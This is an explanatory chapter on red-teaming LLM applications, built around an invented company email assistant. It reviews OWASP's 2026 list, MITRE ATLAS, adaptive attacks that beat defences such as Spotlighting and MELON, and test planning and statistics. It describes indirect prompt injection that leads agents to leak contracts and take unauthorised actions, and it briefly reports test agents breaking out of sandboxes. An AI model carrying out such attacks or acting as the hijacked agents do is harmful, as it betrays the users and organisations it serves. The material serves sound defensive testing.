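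Prompt injection came first again, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten by number of incidents alone. Misinformation, meaning false or unsupported output that people or programs act on, finished seventh. Voters ranked it near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident records. Sensitive Information Disclosure, in second place, and Excessive Agency, which rose from sixth to third, had similar rankings in the vote and the data. Excessive Agency describes an application that can do more than its job requires.

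The new order also changes the identifiers. LLM03 meant Supply Chain in the 2025 edition and now means Excessive Agency. If a supplier promises protection against "LLM03" in a contract without naming a year, the term could refer to either risk.

### Why so few incidents involve prompt injection

OWASP attributes the gap to good defence. "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," it writes in a report quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. This could well be part of the answer. If the email assistant's approval rule holds back a message containing a stolen contract, the injection has worked but the theft has failed, and nobody is likely to report the incident to a public database.

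The explanation fits less well with what OWASP's leaders believe about the defences. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. Limits on what a deceived model can do might still reduce the damage, but only in companies that have built them, and Excessive Agency is in third place because many applications have too few. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of confidential data, yet disclosure ranks high in both the records and the vote, so strong defence does not seem to have kept the number of recorded leaks low.

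Under-reporting would produce the same gap. In the attack on the email assistant, the employee sees a normal summary and the mail server's log shows a message from a legitimate account, so the company may never find out. If it does, it has little reason to publish details of an internal tool's failure.

The choice of databases could also explain both halves of the disagreement, while good defence explains only the low number for prompt injection. Vulnerability databases are designed for flaws that a supplier can usually correct in widely used products. Prompt injection is a general property of language models, and an assistant that one company built for its own staff does not belong in such a database. Misinformation can embarrass a company in public, which makes it a natural fit for a database of AI harms.

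Some prompt injection cases may also have been filed under other categories. An attack can begin with an injected instruction, continue because the assistant has too many permissions, and end in a leak. If a classifier files it under Sensitive Information Disclosure, it isn't counted as prompt injection. Or attackers may use injection less than practitioners fear, because stolen passwords are easier to use.

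These explanations lead to different predictions, so OWASP or someone else could test them. If good defences are stopping attacks, companies' logs should show many blocked attempts, and companies with poor defences should suffer more successful attacks. If victims are failing to report, the firms they hire to investigate break-ins should have far more cases on file than the public databases do. A reviewer who suspects that incidents were misclassified could reread a few hundred disclosure records and look for incidents that began with an injection.

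Until someone does this, the low incident count is weak evidence either way. Treating it as a sign of danger would be a mistake, because then no number of incidents, high or low, could lower prompt injection's ranking. Better reasons to take prompt injection seriously are that nobody can reliably prevent it and that researchers have repeatedly made it work against real products.

### How the weighting keeps an item first

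To see the effect of giving the vote 75 per cent of the weight, suppose each category has one score for the vote and another for the incident data, both from 0 to 100, and its final score is 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents.

| Category | Vote (invented) | Incidents (invented) | Final score at 75/25 | Final score at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 100 | 10 | 77.5 | 55 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
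| Excessive Agency | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Misinformation | 30 | 90 | 45 | 60 |

With the vote weighted at 75 per cent, prompt injection leads comfortably despite having the lowest incident score. It would score 75 and stay on top even with no recorded incidents. In this example, it loses first place once the vote's weight falls below two thirds, and it comes last of the four when the weights are equal.

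OWASP's real scores will differ, and it may combine them differently. But the arithmetic shows that, with a quarter of the weight, the incident data can add at most 25 points on a scale of 100, enough to lift misinformation a few places but not to displace a clear favourite. When OWASP (2026) announced the list, Wilson described the new method as "testing that community expertise" against thousands of incidents. For prompt injection, the incident data and the vote gave different results, and the final list followed the vote.

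Giving the vote more weight is still defensible, because the incident data are new and patchy, and hundreds of people who attack and defend these systems probably know things that the databases lack. But a reader learns more from seeing the two rankings side by side than from the combined one. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the data reflect what has caused harm. Misinformation, where the two rankings differ most, is a good place for a builder to start looking for what the profession may be overlooking.

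### Comparing catalogues with cases

*Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (Ogbanufe and Agrawal, 2026) compared 52 ATLAS case studies with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. It used directed content analysis, in which researchers read each case and record which predefined categories fit. The two catalogues overlapped substantially but unevenly. Some OWASP categories rarely appeared in the ATLAS cases. Other gaps involved weaknesses specific to one type of input, such as images or text. OWASP also had no category for what attackers do to prepare.

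The catalogues differ on preparation because they have different purposes. An attacker who spends a week building a copy of a model, as Microsoft's red team did, is not yet exploiting a weakness in an application, so OWASP has no reason to list that step. ATLAS probably has no reason to list misinformation, because a model can invent a bank balance without any attacker. A company could therefore miss early signs of an attack if it used only OWASP's list, or failures that involve no attacker if it used only ATLAS.

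Contributors to both catalogues read the same conference talks and blog posts, so the overlap does not independently confirm that either is right. A weakness that nobody has published will be missing from both.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and mapped what their users did to the ATT&CK catalogue. IT-Online, a South African news site, published the company's summary. The users were using AI to attack other computers, so the study does not measure how often anyone attacks an AI system such as the email assistant.

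In 560 of the 832 cases (67.3 per cent), users had AI help them prepare an attack, for instance by writing malware. Only 54 used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. The share Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the next six. These figures are based on Anthropic's own ratings of accounts it caught and had enough detail to assess, so they may not represent attackers in general.

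The number of techniques an attacker uses is a weak indicator of skill or risk. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. In November 2025, Anthropic disrupted a state-sponsored spying operation in which Claude carried out most steps of the attack with little human help. The operation used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Many medium-risk accounts used about as many techniques, but this operation received the maximum risk score of 100. The danger came from how the model linked the steps together, which ATT&CK had no entry for.

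MITRE may have closed part of this gap since then. Version 20 of ATT&CK added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, along with an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The warning about counting still applies. If a tester reports that the email assistant withstood 30 of 40 techniques, the head of IT learns very little, because three of the remaining ten might together be enough to steal a contract.

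### Attacks that nobody has seen yet

ATT&CK's entries come from real intrusions. This keeps speculation out, but defenders learn about a technique only after someone has been attacked with it. Vishal Thakur of the software company Atlassian has built an alternative called PR3TACK, which lists plausible techniques that nobody has yet observed in use. It covers computer security in general, not AI specifically. Help Net Security's *PR3TACK preemptive framework maps threats before attackers use them* describes its three priority tiers. The high tier requires working code that proves the technique, the medium tier requires a technical argument, and the low tier covers ideas from academic research or unfinished investigations.

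PR3TACK's case against ATT&CK is weaker than it looks. Its materials name two methods that caused real harm but never appeared in ATT&CK, one of them a tactic of the Revix ransomware family for shutting down virtual machines. These examples show that ATT&CK misses attacks that have already happened, but not that anyone can predict future ones. PR3TACK is at version 0.1, so it is too early to judge its predictions. In a few years, someone will be able to count how many of its entries attackers went on to use.

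A list of plausible attacks can also grow indefinitely, and every entry takes time to test. Still, new AI products have little history, so a team that waited for incidents would have almost nothing to test. MITRE's grades are a reasonable compromise, since ATLAS includes techniques that have worked only in a laboratory and labels them Feasible. PR3TACK is better used as a source of ideas once a team has tested the known attacks. One of its categories, Cognitive Manipulation, includes wearing down security analysts with a stream of alerts until they stop paying attention. The same tactic could work on the employees who approve the assistant's outgoing messages, and a tester can try it in an afternoon by flooding their queue with harmless requests before adding a bad one.

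### Reducing a catalogue to the entries that apply

The assistant's builders should start with the system rather than the catalogue. They write down every place where text enters the assistant, every store it can search and every action it can take. Next to each input, they note who can write there. For example, anyone can send an email, but only employees can add to the document store. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide to the list by the security testing firm Citadelo, recommends working out at this point the worst outcome if each source contained malicious instructions.

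The team then goes through the catalogue and names the feature that makes each entry possible, as Respan advises. If there is no such feature, either the entry doesn't apply or the description of the system is incomplete. OWASP's list is short enough to do in full:

| OWASP 2026 entry | Relevant feature of the assistant | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt Injection | It reads emails from strangers | Send malicious emails |
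| 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure | It searches mailboxes and documents | Test together with injection |
| 3. Excessive Agency | It sends messages in an employee's name | Check permissions and try to get around the approval rule |
| 4. Supply Chain | It depends on a rented model and outside software | Check the software and question the developer |
| 5. Data and Model Poisoning | It retrieves old emails and documents | Plant a false document, and ask the developer about training data |
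| 6. Unbounded Consumption | Each summary costs money | Send very long emails and check the spending limit |
| 7. Misinformation | Employees act on its summaries | Compare summaries with the original emails |
| 8. Hidden Context Exposure | Its prompt contains standing instructions | Make sure they contain no passwords |
| 9. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | None, unless it searches by numerical similarity | Ask the programmers how the search works |
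| 10. Improper Output Handling | The mail program displays its output | Check whether links or images load automatically |

Almost every entry stays, which is normal for a list of ten broad weaknesses. The filter saves work when the team applies it to ATLAS. The team should pick one attacker and ask what access that person has. A stranger with an email account can attempt indirect prompt injection. Two more techniques follow from it. Data from AI Services covers collecting data through the assistant, and Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation covers sending it out through the assistant's own tools. In that order, the three techniques describe the theft of the contract, so the testers should try them as one attack.

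Whether other entries apply depends on the deployment. RAG Credential Harvesting matters if somebody has saved passwords in the document store. The version of AI Agent Context Poisoning that targets memory applies only if the assistant keeps notes between sessions. The team can set aside Modify AI Agent Configuration for this attacker, because a stranger has no access to the settings. It can also set aside copying the model, since a stranger cannot query it directly and the model belongs to the developer anyway.

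The team should repeat the exercise for a dishonest employee, who has different access, and again for an intruder with a stolen password. Each time, the team will restore a few entries in the matrix that it removed when considering the stranger.

The remaining entries will overlap. OWASP's Prompt Injection and ATLAS's indirect sub-technique both cover the same malicious email, so they need only one test. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, the OWASP list now includes an appendix linking its ten entries to nine other frameworks and catalogues, which makes duplicates easier to find.

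The team should order its tests by how much harm each attack could do to this company, and treat OWASP's ranking only as a hint. The false bank details belong near the top, because the loss could be large and the company has no control against them yet. Testing whether overlong emails can run up a large bill can wait, if someone sets a spending limit. Where two attacks would do similar harm, the team can use the maturity grades to start with the one that real attackers have already used.

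Testing some entries requires access that the testers don't have. Anyone who can send an email can try an injection, but checking whether someone tampered with the model's training data requires the developer's records. Respan warns against counting such an entry as a pass. The team should mark it "untested" and send the developer a written question.

The finished list fits on a page or two. It should name the ATLAS release and the OWASP edition, and give a one-line reason for every entry the team removed, so that the list can be updated when the assistant changes. For example, if the programmers later give the assistant a memory, someone can search the list for "keeps no notes between sessions" and put the memory attack back.

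## Planning a red-team exercise and interpreting its results

The testers now have a page or two of techniques that might work against the email assistant. Before they try any of them, the company has to decide what kind of test it wants, because "AI red-teaming" can refer to several different exercises.

### How red-teaming differs from other tests

A penetration test searches a defined system, such as a mail server, for flaws. The testers list as many as they can find in the time available. A red team starts with an adversary's goal, such as obtaining a contract, and pursues it by any route that works, including taking advantage of a hurried employee. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction. The two exercises overlap in practice because a red team has to find flaws before it can use them.

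A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. Testers run it the same way on every model, which makes it good for comparing models. But *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account by Microsoft's AI red team, points out that benchmarks measure only harms that somebody has already defined. A red team can look for unfamiliar harms and tailor its attempts to one product, but this takes much more human effort.

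A safety evaluation tests what harmful things a model will produce or do, such as giving instructions for a weapon, whether or not anyone is attacking it. Much of what people call AI red-teaming is close to this, because testers type prompts into a chatbot until it produces something forbidden. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, cites experts who consider this more like stress-testing software than traditional red-teaming. A buyer who misses the difference could pay for a test in which the model refuses a thousand requests for bomb-making instructions, and still not know whether a stranger could extract a contract by sending an email.

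### Testing the model or the whole assistant

Testers can attack the rented model alone, through the developer's interface, or the whole assistant, including its mailboxes, filter and approval rule. Testing only the model is cheaper because nobody has to build an imitation company and a program can send thousands of attempts overnight. The results are also relevant to every product that uses the model.

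Such tests also help a company choose a model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, publishes comparisons. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a public contest in which the number of successful attacks differed sharply among 13 leading models. More capable models were not consistently safer.

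Testing the model separately also shows how much the company relies on the approval rule. Suppose the model follows the instructions in 30 of 100 malicious emails and the rule stops all 30. A test of the whole assistant would find no leaks, just as it would if the model had followed none. But in the first case, a single bug in the approval rule would expose the company, and the managers wouldn't know about that risk.

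The argument for testing the whole system is that attackers do the same. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks on a model may not work in the finished product, and that testers who ignore the ordinary software around the model will miss flaws that attackers can use. In one of their cases, an AI video-processing application contained an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, which testers could not have discovered by prompting the model. An attacker could upload a crafted file and potentially reach internal resources.

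The email company should spend most of its testing budget on the whole assistant rather than the model alone, because the harm happens when a message is sent or an employee believes a false answer, and the company cannot retrain the model. If the testers record whether the model followed the instruction, whether the filter flagged it and whether the approval rule held, the exercise will show both the outcome of each attempt and how close it came to doing more harm.

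### Before the first attempt

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm and working back to the attacks that could cause it. The company already has three harms in mind: a message reaching an outsider without approval, a document reaching the wrong colleague, and false bank details appearing in an answer. For each, the testers write down what will count as success. For the first, success should require a message in the mail server's log, and the model agreeing to send one isn't enough.

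The next choice is how much access the attacker has. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can inspect a model's internals, those who see its output and the numerical scores behind it, and those who see only the output. A stranger who emails the assistant may not even see the output, because the summary goes to the employee.

There is a case for telling the testers how the assistant and its defences work. A real attacker may have months to learn this, or may know a former employee, while the testers have perhaps two weeks. Nasr and colleagues advise companies to tell human testers about every defence in the system. They also tested an automated attack against MELON, a defence that runs each task twice to catch injected actions. The attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95 per cent with full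 knowledge. Whatever the company decides to tell the testers, they need to record what they knew.

Someone with authority over the mail system then permits the exercise in writing, since the same acts without permission could be a crime. The terms, known as "rules of engagement", cover who may attack which systems and accounts, on which dates, and what is off limits, such as reading real employees' mail or deceiving customers. They also name a person who can stop the test at any hour. The company can authorize tests only on its own systems. The model runs on the developer's computers, so the testers also have to check the developer's terms and ask if these are unclear. Before their study with human attackers, Nasr and colleagues contacted every provider whose service they used.

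The testers work on a copy of the assistant. The programmers fill it with invented mailboxes and contracts, give it passwords that work nowhere else, and connect it to a mail server that stores outgoing messages instead of delivering them. Each fake contract contains a unique string of characters so that the testers can trace where the contract went. The network block must run outside the assistant so that the assistant cannot change it. Somebody should try to get past the block before the exercise begins, because AI agents under test broke into real organisations in 2026.

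CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a series of tests from January 2025 that are a good model for this set-up. Staff used AgentDojo, a free testing framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack and banking. In each test, an agent receives a legitimate task and reads data that contains an attack. If it carries out the attacker's task, the testers count it as hijacked. To test whether an agent would run a malicious program, staff gave it a sealed-off software environment that stood in for the user's computer.

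The test copy will differ somewhat from the live assistant, so the testers should list the differences and repeat a few harmless attacks on the live assistant, using a mailbox set up for the purpose.

### Running the attempts

Manual attempts should come first, because a person reading the assistant's responses can notice and pursue oddities, such as less careful handling of calendar invitations than of emails. Once an attack works, a program can repeat it hundreds of times with varied wording. Microsoft's team built a free tool for this called PyRIT, which generates prompts, runs multi-step attacks and scores the responses.

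Automation has limits that more computing won't remove. As CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* observes, a tool cannot determine which failures are worth testing for. People may still be better attackers, too. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while human participants broke all of them. But the human result pools the attempts of more than 500 contest participants, so it doesn't prove that one hired tester will outperform a program.

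Testers can also overestimate an attack if they refine it on one email thread until it works, because this shows only that it works on that thread. CAISI staff developed their attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and measured success on the others, a method that other testers can easily copy.

The team then has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. The mail log shows whether a message was sent, but someone has to read an answer to see whether the bank details in it are false. A second language model can make the initial judgments. Nasr and colleagues found such automated graders unreliable, since attacks can deceive them too, and checked their own successes by hand. A grader can err in either direction, so a person should reread a sample of the attempts marked as failures as well as successes. This review takes longer than people expect. At GRT 2, a public red-teaming event,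 judges worked all weekend to evaluate the reports by hand, according to CSET.

### Severity, repair and retesting

Success rates alone are a poor guide to what the company should fix first. CAISI staff tried five hijacking tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 per cent, but the tasks differed greatly in how often they succeeded and how much damage they would do. File theft had a low success rate, but CAISI still advises taking it seriously. Running a malicious program was both easy to trigger and dangerous.

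The testers therefore grade each finding by the harm it could do, the access it requires and the controls that stand in its way. Results for the email assistant might look like this:

| Invented finding | Successes | Severity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email makes the assistant write its summary in capitals | 45 of 100 | Low | Nothing leaves the company and nobody is misled |
| A document reaches the wrong colleague | 4 of 300 | Medium | The rate is over the 1 per cent limit, but the company can delete the document |
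| False bank details appear in an answer | 9 of 100 | Critical | An employee could pay the attacker, and no control prevents it |
| An unapproved message reaches a consultant through an internal mailing list | 1 of 20 | Critical | The limit is zero |

The most frequent finding is the least serious, though it does confirm that the model takes orders from strangers.

In the report, the testers give the steps needed to repeat each finding, the number of attempts and successes, the access they had, and the versions they attacked. They also list what they didn't try. Feffer and colleagues ask for this list because, when a report doesn't mention a risk, readers otherwise can't tell whether the testers found nothing or never looked. The full report contains working attacks, so only the people fixing the problems should get it. The person approving the launch needs the findings, the grades and the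 list of what the testers didn't try.

Microsoft's red team only finds problems, and the product teams fix them. This division is sensible because testers who design a repair would later be testing their own work. The programmers may be tempted to block only the exact wording the testers used. That fix would pass a repeat of the same test but stop almost nothing else. For the mailing list, a proper repair would make the software look up every member of a list before deciding whether a message is going outside.

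After the repair, the testers repeat the old attacks several times, then use their knowledge of how the repair works to look for new ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe several rounds of this on Microsoft's Phi-3 language models. They warn that a repair can create new risks, which is one reason to test more than the part that changed. The company should keep the old attacks and run them again whenever the developer replaces the model. Rerunning them will show whether an old problem has returned, but it gives only weak evidence about attacks that nobody has tried.

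### What happens when attackers adapt

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in light of the defence. In CAISI's January 2025 tests, such attacks succeeded far more often than existing ones. The agent ran on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. A red team from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best of them succeeded 81 per cent of the time on tasks the team had not used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated settings.

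That model is now two years old, so the 81 per cent figure is a poor guide to current products. The gap between the two figures is more useful, because anyone who saw only the first would have underestimated the same model's weakness more than sevenfold.

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, did something similar to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get forbidden output). Most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero. With adaptive attacks, the rate rose above 90 per cent for most of the defences. These are some of the results for prompt injection:

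| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
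| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. They also can't be used to predict what will happen to the email company. For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. Against the detectors, the attacking program also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger sending emails would not get.

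Even so, a buyer should give very little weight to a supplier's claim that almost no attacks on a fixed list succeed. MetaSecAlign's published attack success rate on such a list was 2 per cent. Adding detectors doesn't solve the problem, since the attacks still got through when the researchers combined several detectors. The researchers do consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers, and that is roughly what the company can expect from its filter.

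All 12 defences depend on how some model responds to text, so these results are no evidence against the approval rule.

### What public competitions add

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at the security company Gray Swan AI, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, reports the largest numbers. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking AI agents in 44 simulated workplaces. The agents ran on 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get an agent to break its rules, and more than 62,000 of these attempts succeeded, with repeated successes against every model.

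The contest recorded 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, a rate of about 3.4 per cent, but the published overall rate is 12.7 per cent. The difference is probably mostly because the organisers calculated their rate per user session instead of per attempt. A success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what the testers divided by.

Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, against 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly into the conversation. For forbidden actions, such as making an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent. The comparison isn't quite even, because one of the four categories of rule-breaking has no figure for hidden attacks. Still, the difference is large, and a stranger attacking the email assistant would have to hide the attack in something it reads.

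The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. With one attempt per forbidden behaviour, the attacks produced 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure was close to 100 per cent for most models. Each attack had already worked against at least one model, so these results apply to an attacker who starts with a collection of proven attacks. Such collections do circulate.

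In the later contest that CAISI analysed, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. This result may be less serious than it sounds, because each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, and a model that failed only once would count as broken, just like one that failed thousands of times.

Developers also publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. A reader should find out whether the attackers adapted, how many attempts each had, what the developer counted as one attempt, and whether the developer switched on safeguards that the customer won't get.

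### The arithmetic of success and failure

Suppose the testers send the assistant 60 malicious emails and none succeeds. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the chance that all 60 fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup>. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 4.9 per cent, and lower when *p* is higher. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true success rate is below about 5 per cent.

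Dividing 3 by the number of clean attempts gives a quick approximation. The result is 5 per cent for 60 attempts and 1 per cent for 300, close to the 299 attempts in the acceptance test.

For an attacker who keeps sending emails, a 2 per cent chance per email becomes 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64 per cent, over 50 of them. The next table combines the two calculations:

| Clean attempts in the test | Highest rate still plausible | Chance, at that rate, that at least one of 50 emails works |
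|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 92% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The last column shows the worst case, and the true rate may be far lower. But a manager who wants to use this kind of evidence alone to rule out success by a determined sender needs thousands of test attempts.

Small tests are also imprecise when some attempts succeed. Three successes in 50 attempts is a rate of 6 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 17 per cent. If one supplier reports 6 per cent and another 10 per cent from tests of this size, that difference gives the company no good reason to prefer the first.

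All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, which they seldom are. Sixty emails might consist of six wordings sent ten times each. If the assistant always treats copies of the same wording alike, the testers have six results instead of 60, and the highest plausible rate is 39 per cent. Testers can address this by varying the attacks as well as repeating them, and by reporting how many distinct attacks they tried.

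Correlation between attempts can also work against the attacker. CAISI staff repeated each of their five hijacking tasks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have worked. Some attacks probably fail however often the attacker repeats them, while others work almost at once. An attacker who only resends the same email will therefore do worse than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

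An attacker who learns from each failure can do much better. By the fortieth email, the attacker has 39 earlier results to learn from, so the chance of success is higher than it was for the first, and formulas that assume a constant rate don't apply. A success rate also reflects the testers' choice of emails as much as it reflects the assistant, and an attacker won't draw emails at random from the testers' collection.

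Defences can fail together too. If two filters each miss 5 per cent of attacks independently, only 0.25 per cent of attacks will get past both. If they tend to miss the same attacks, nearly 5 per cent could get past both. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, especially those from the same developer, which is a reason to expect such overlap. A company that uses one model to check another should test the pair together instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

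### What a clean report is worth

If the testers report no successes, the company can stop worrying about the simplest forms of the attacks they tried, at least until it changes the model or adds a tool. It cannot conclude much more because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, failing to break a defence never proves that it is robust.

The value of a clean report therefore depends on the testers' effort and skill. Unskilled testers will often produce one, and so will testers who spend only two days trying a published list of attacks. The manager should ask how many days the testers spent, whether they revised their attacks after failures, and whether they have broken similar products before.

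The company can also check the testers directly. Before the exercise, a programmer plants a known weakness in the copy of the assistant, for example by switching off the approval rule for one mailbox, and tells only the head of IT. If the testers miss it, the company can conclude little from their not reporting other weaknesses. Finding it is some evidence of competence, though a planted flaw may be easier to find than a real one.

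### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming comes close to security theatre when companies and regulators treat it as the answer to every risk. Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. They examined six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on Claude 1 and Claude 2, and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold a model.

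Feffer and colleagues found other signs of security theatre. Crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to pursue the failures that were easiest to produce. Only half the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. Descriptions of the repairs were often too vague for outsiders to judge whether the repairs had worked. They also see a conflict in who does the testing, because employees may never recommend blocking their own company's release, and outsiders who might recommend this often have no power to stop the release.

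Their conclusion is milder than the word "theatre" suggests. They accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, and note that in every case it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Developers may also have blocked no releases because they fixed the problems before launch. The six exercises took place before 2024, so they are poor evidence of how developers treat findings today.

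*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen, 2025), which shares an author, Anusha Sinha, with the 2024 paper, offers one reply to the criticism. It presents AI red-teaming as a specialised form of cyber red-teaming and argues that AI red teams should borrow the older field's formal rules of engagement, methods for imitating realistic adversaries and experience in building repeatable tools. It also argues that cyber red teams can learn from AI red teams, because AI systems fail in new ways and often contain bugs that nobody can patch. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* partly supports this view, describing red-teaming as relatively mature in cybersecurity and less clearly defined in AI.

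Bullwinkel and colleagues offer a different defence. They argue that repeated rounds of attack and repair raise the cost of breaking in, ideally above what the attacker stands to gain, but they don't claim that red-teaming can make a system secure. They expect layers of defence to largely contain prompt injection, as they have the buffer overflow, a common software flaw of the early 2000s. This is more hopeful than David C's view that prompt injection may never be properly fixed, but the two views are compatible because a flaw can be contained without being removed. However, their Microsoft paper consists of lessons and five case studies from the team's own work. It has no figures comparing products before and after red-teaming, so the number of products alone gives a sceptic no reason to be persuaded.

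Better procedure would answer the complaint about vagueness. An exercise is much harder to pass off as proof of general safety if it states the adversary, the success criterion and what the testers left out. The complaint about power is harder to answer, because managers can ignore a well-run exercise as easily as a bad one. Bugs that nobody can patch make this worse. The next step after finding an ordinary flaw is usually obvious, but after a successful prompt injection, management may have to remove a feature that customers want or accept the risk, and it will be under pressure to avoid both.

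The email company has some protection against this, because the head of IT wrote the pass marks before the test and the risk committee has to sign any change to them. If the company were going to launch whatever the testers found, their work could still help the programmers, but nobody should cite it as a reason for approving the launch.

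## How findings pass between frameworks, catalogues and red teams

The testers found that a confidential file could reach an outside consultant through an internal mailing list. The head of IT had described that danger in the risk register weeks earlier, and the programmers later changed a few lines of code in response. In between, the problem passed among people who use different documents and vocabularies. The records below follow it from the risk register to the code change. Their numbers and results are invented.

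### From the register to a list of attacks

The head of IT writes this entry in week 1:

| Field | Risk-register entry R-07 |
|---|---|
| Asset | Contracts and other confidential files |
| Event | An outsider's email makes the assistant send a file out of the company |
| Harm | The company cannot get the file back, and competitors may learn its prices |
| Owner | Head of IT |
| Limit | No message to an outside address without an employee's approval |
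| Controls | Approval rule, document permissions, filter for suspicious instructions |
| Evidence | None yet |

A governance framework prompted the questions in the left-hand column, and the company supplied the answers. The limit, for example, responds to an action in NIST AI 600-1, the agency's guidance on generative AI. In the version reproduced by the Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue that maps its own controls to other documents, organisations should set minimum thresholds and review them as part of "go/no-go" deployment decisions.

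The entry gives the testers a target. Without it, they would probably choose easier goals, such as making the assistant swear, and could spend a week on those without trying to steal a contract.

In week 2 the testers look for catalogue entries that match the event:

| Step in the attack | Catalogue entry | Mitigations MITRE lists |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction enters the prompt | ATLAS AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection; OWASP LLM01:2026, Prompt Injection | Logging, guardrails, limits on tool use when the agent handles untrusted data |
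| The assistant finds the contract | ATLAS, Data from AI Services | Human approval of the agent's actions |
| The assistant sends the contract out | ATLAS AML.T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation; OWASP LLM03:2026, Excessive Agency | Restricted tool permissions, human approval |

The catalogue adds details that the register lacks. PromptRiskDB's copy of AML.T0086 lists several ways to get data out, including sending emails, changing documents, updating customer records and generating images. An attacker can also encode the data in whatever the agent passes to the tool. The testers therefore have to check for more than a contract attached to an outgoing message. The assistant might put the price in the title of a calendar invitation, which a team working from memory could easily overlook.

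### From a catalogue entry to a runnable test

A catalogue entry describes an attack in general terms, so somebody still has to decide which emails to send and what will count as success. The testers write this plan in week 3:

| Field | Test plan for R-07 |
|---|---|
| Success | The mail server's log shows an unapproved message to an outside recipient with contents from a fake contract |
| Attacker | A stranger with an email account; the testers also know how the approval rule works |
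| Sequence | All three ATLAS techniques in one attempt |
| Routes | Ordinary message, blind copy, calendar invitation, internal mailing list |
| Attempts | 20 for each route, in at least five wordings |
| Pass mark | No successes |
| Record | Versions of the model and software, and what the model, filter and rule each did |

MITRE is trying to make this step less work with emulation playbooks, which are attack scenarios that a computer can run. Cunningham and Dotter report that the initial scenarios included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, with code written for Ansible, a free tool that runs a written list of steps. A playbook for the email assistant would restore the test copy, deliver the malicious email, request a summary, search the mail log and save the result. MITRE's code lets users choose the model, so they can run the same attack on the current model and its replacement.

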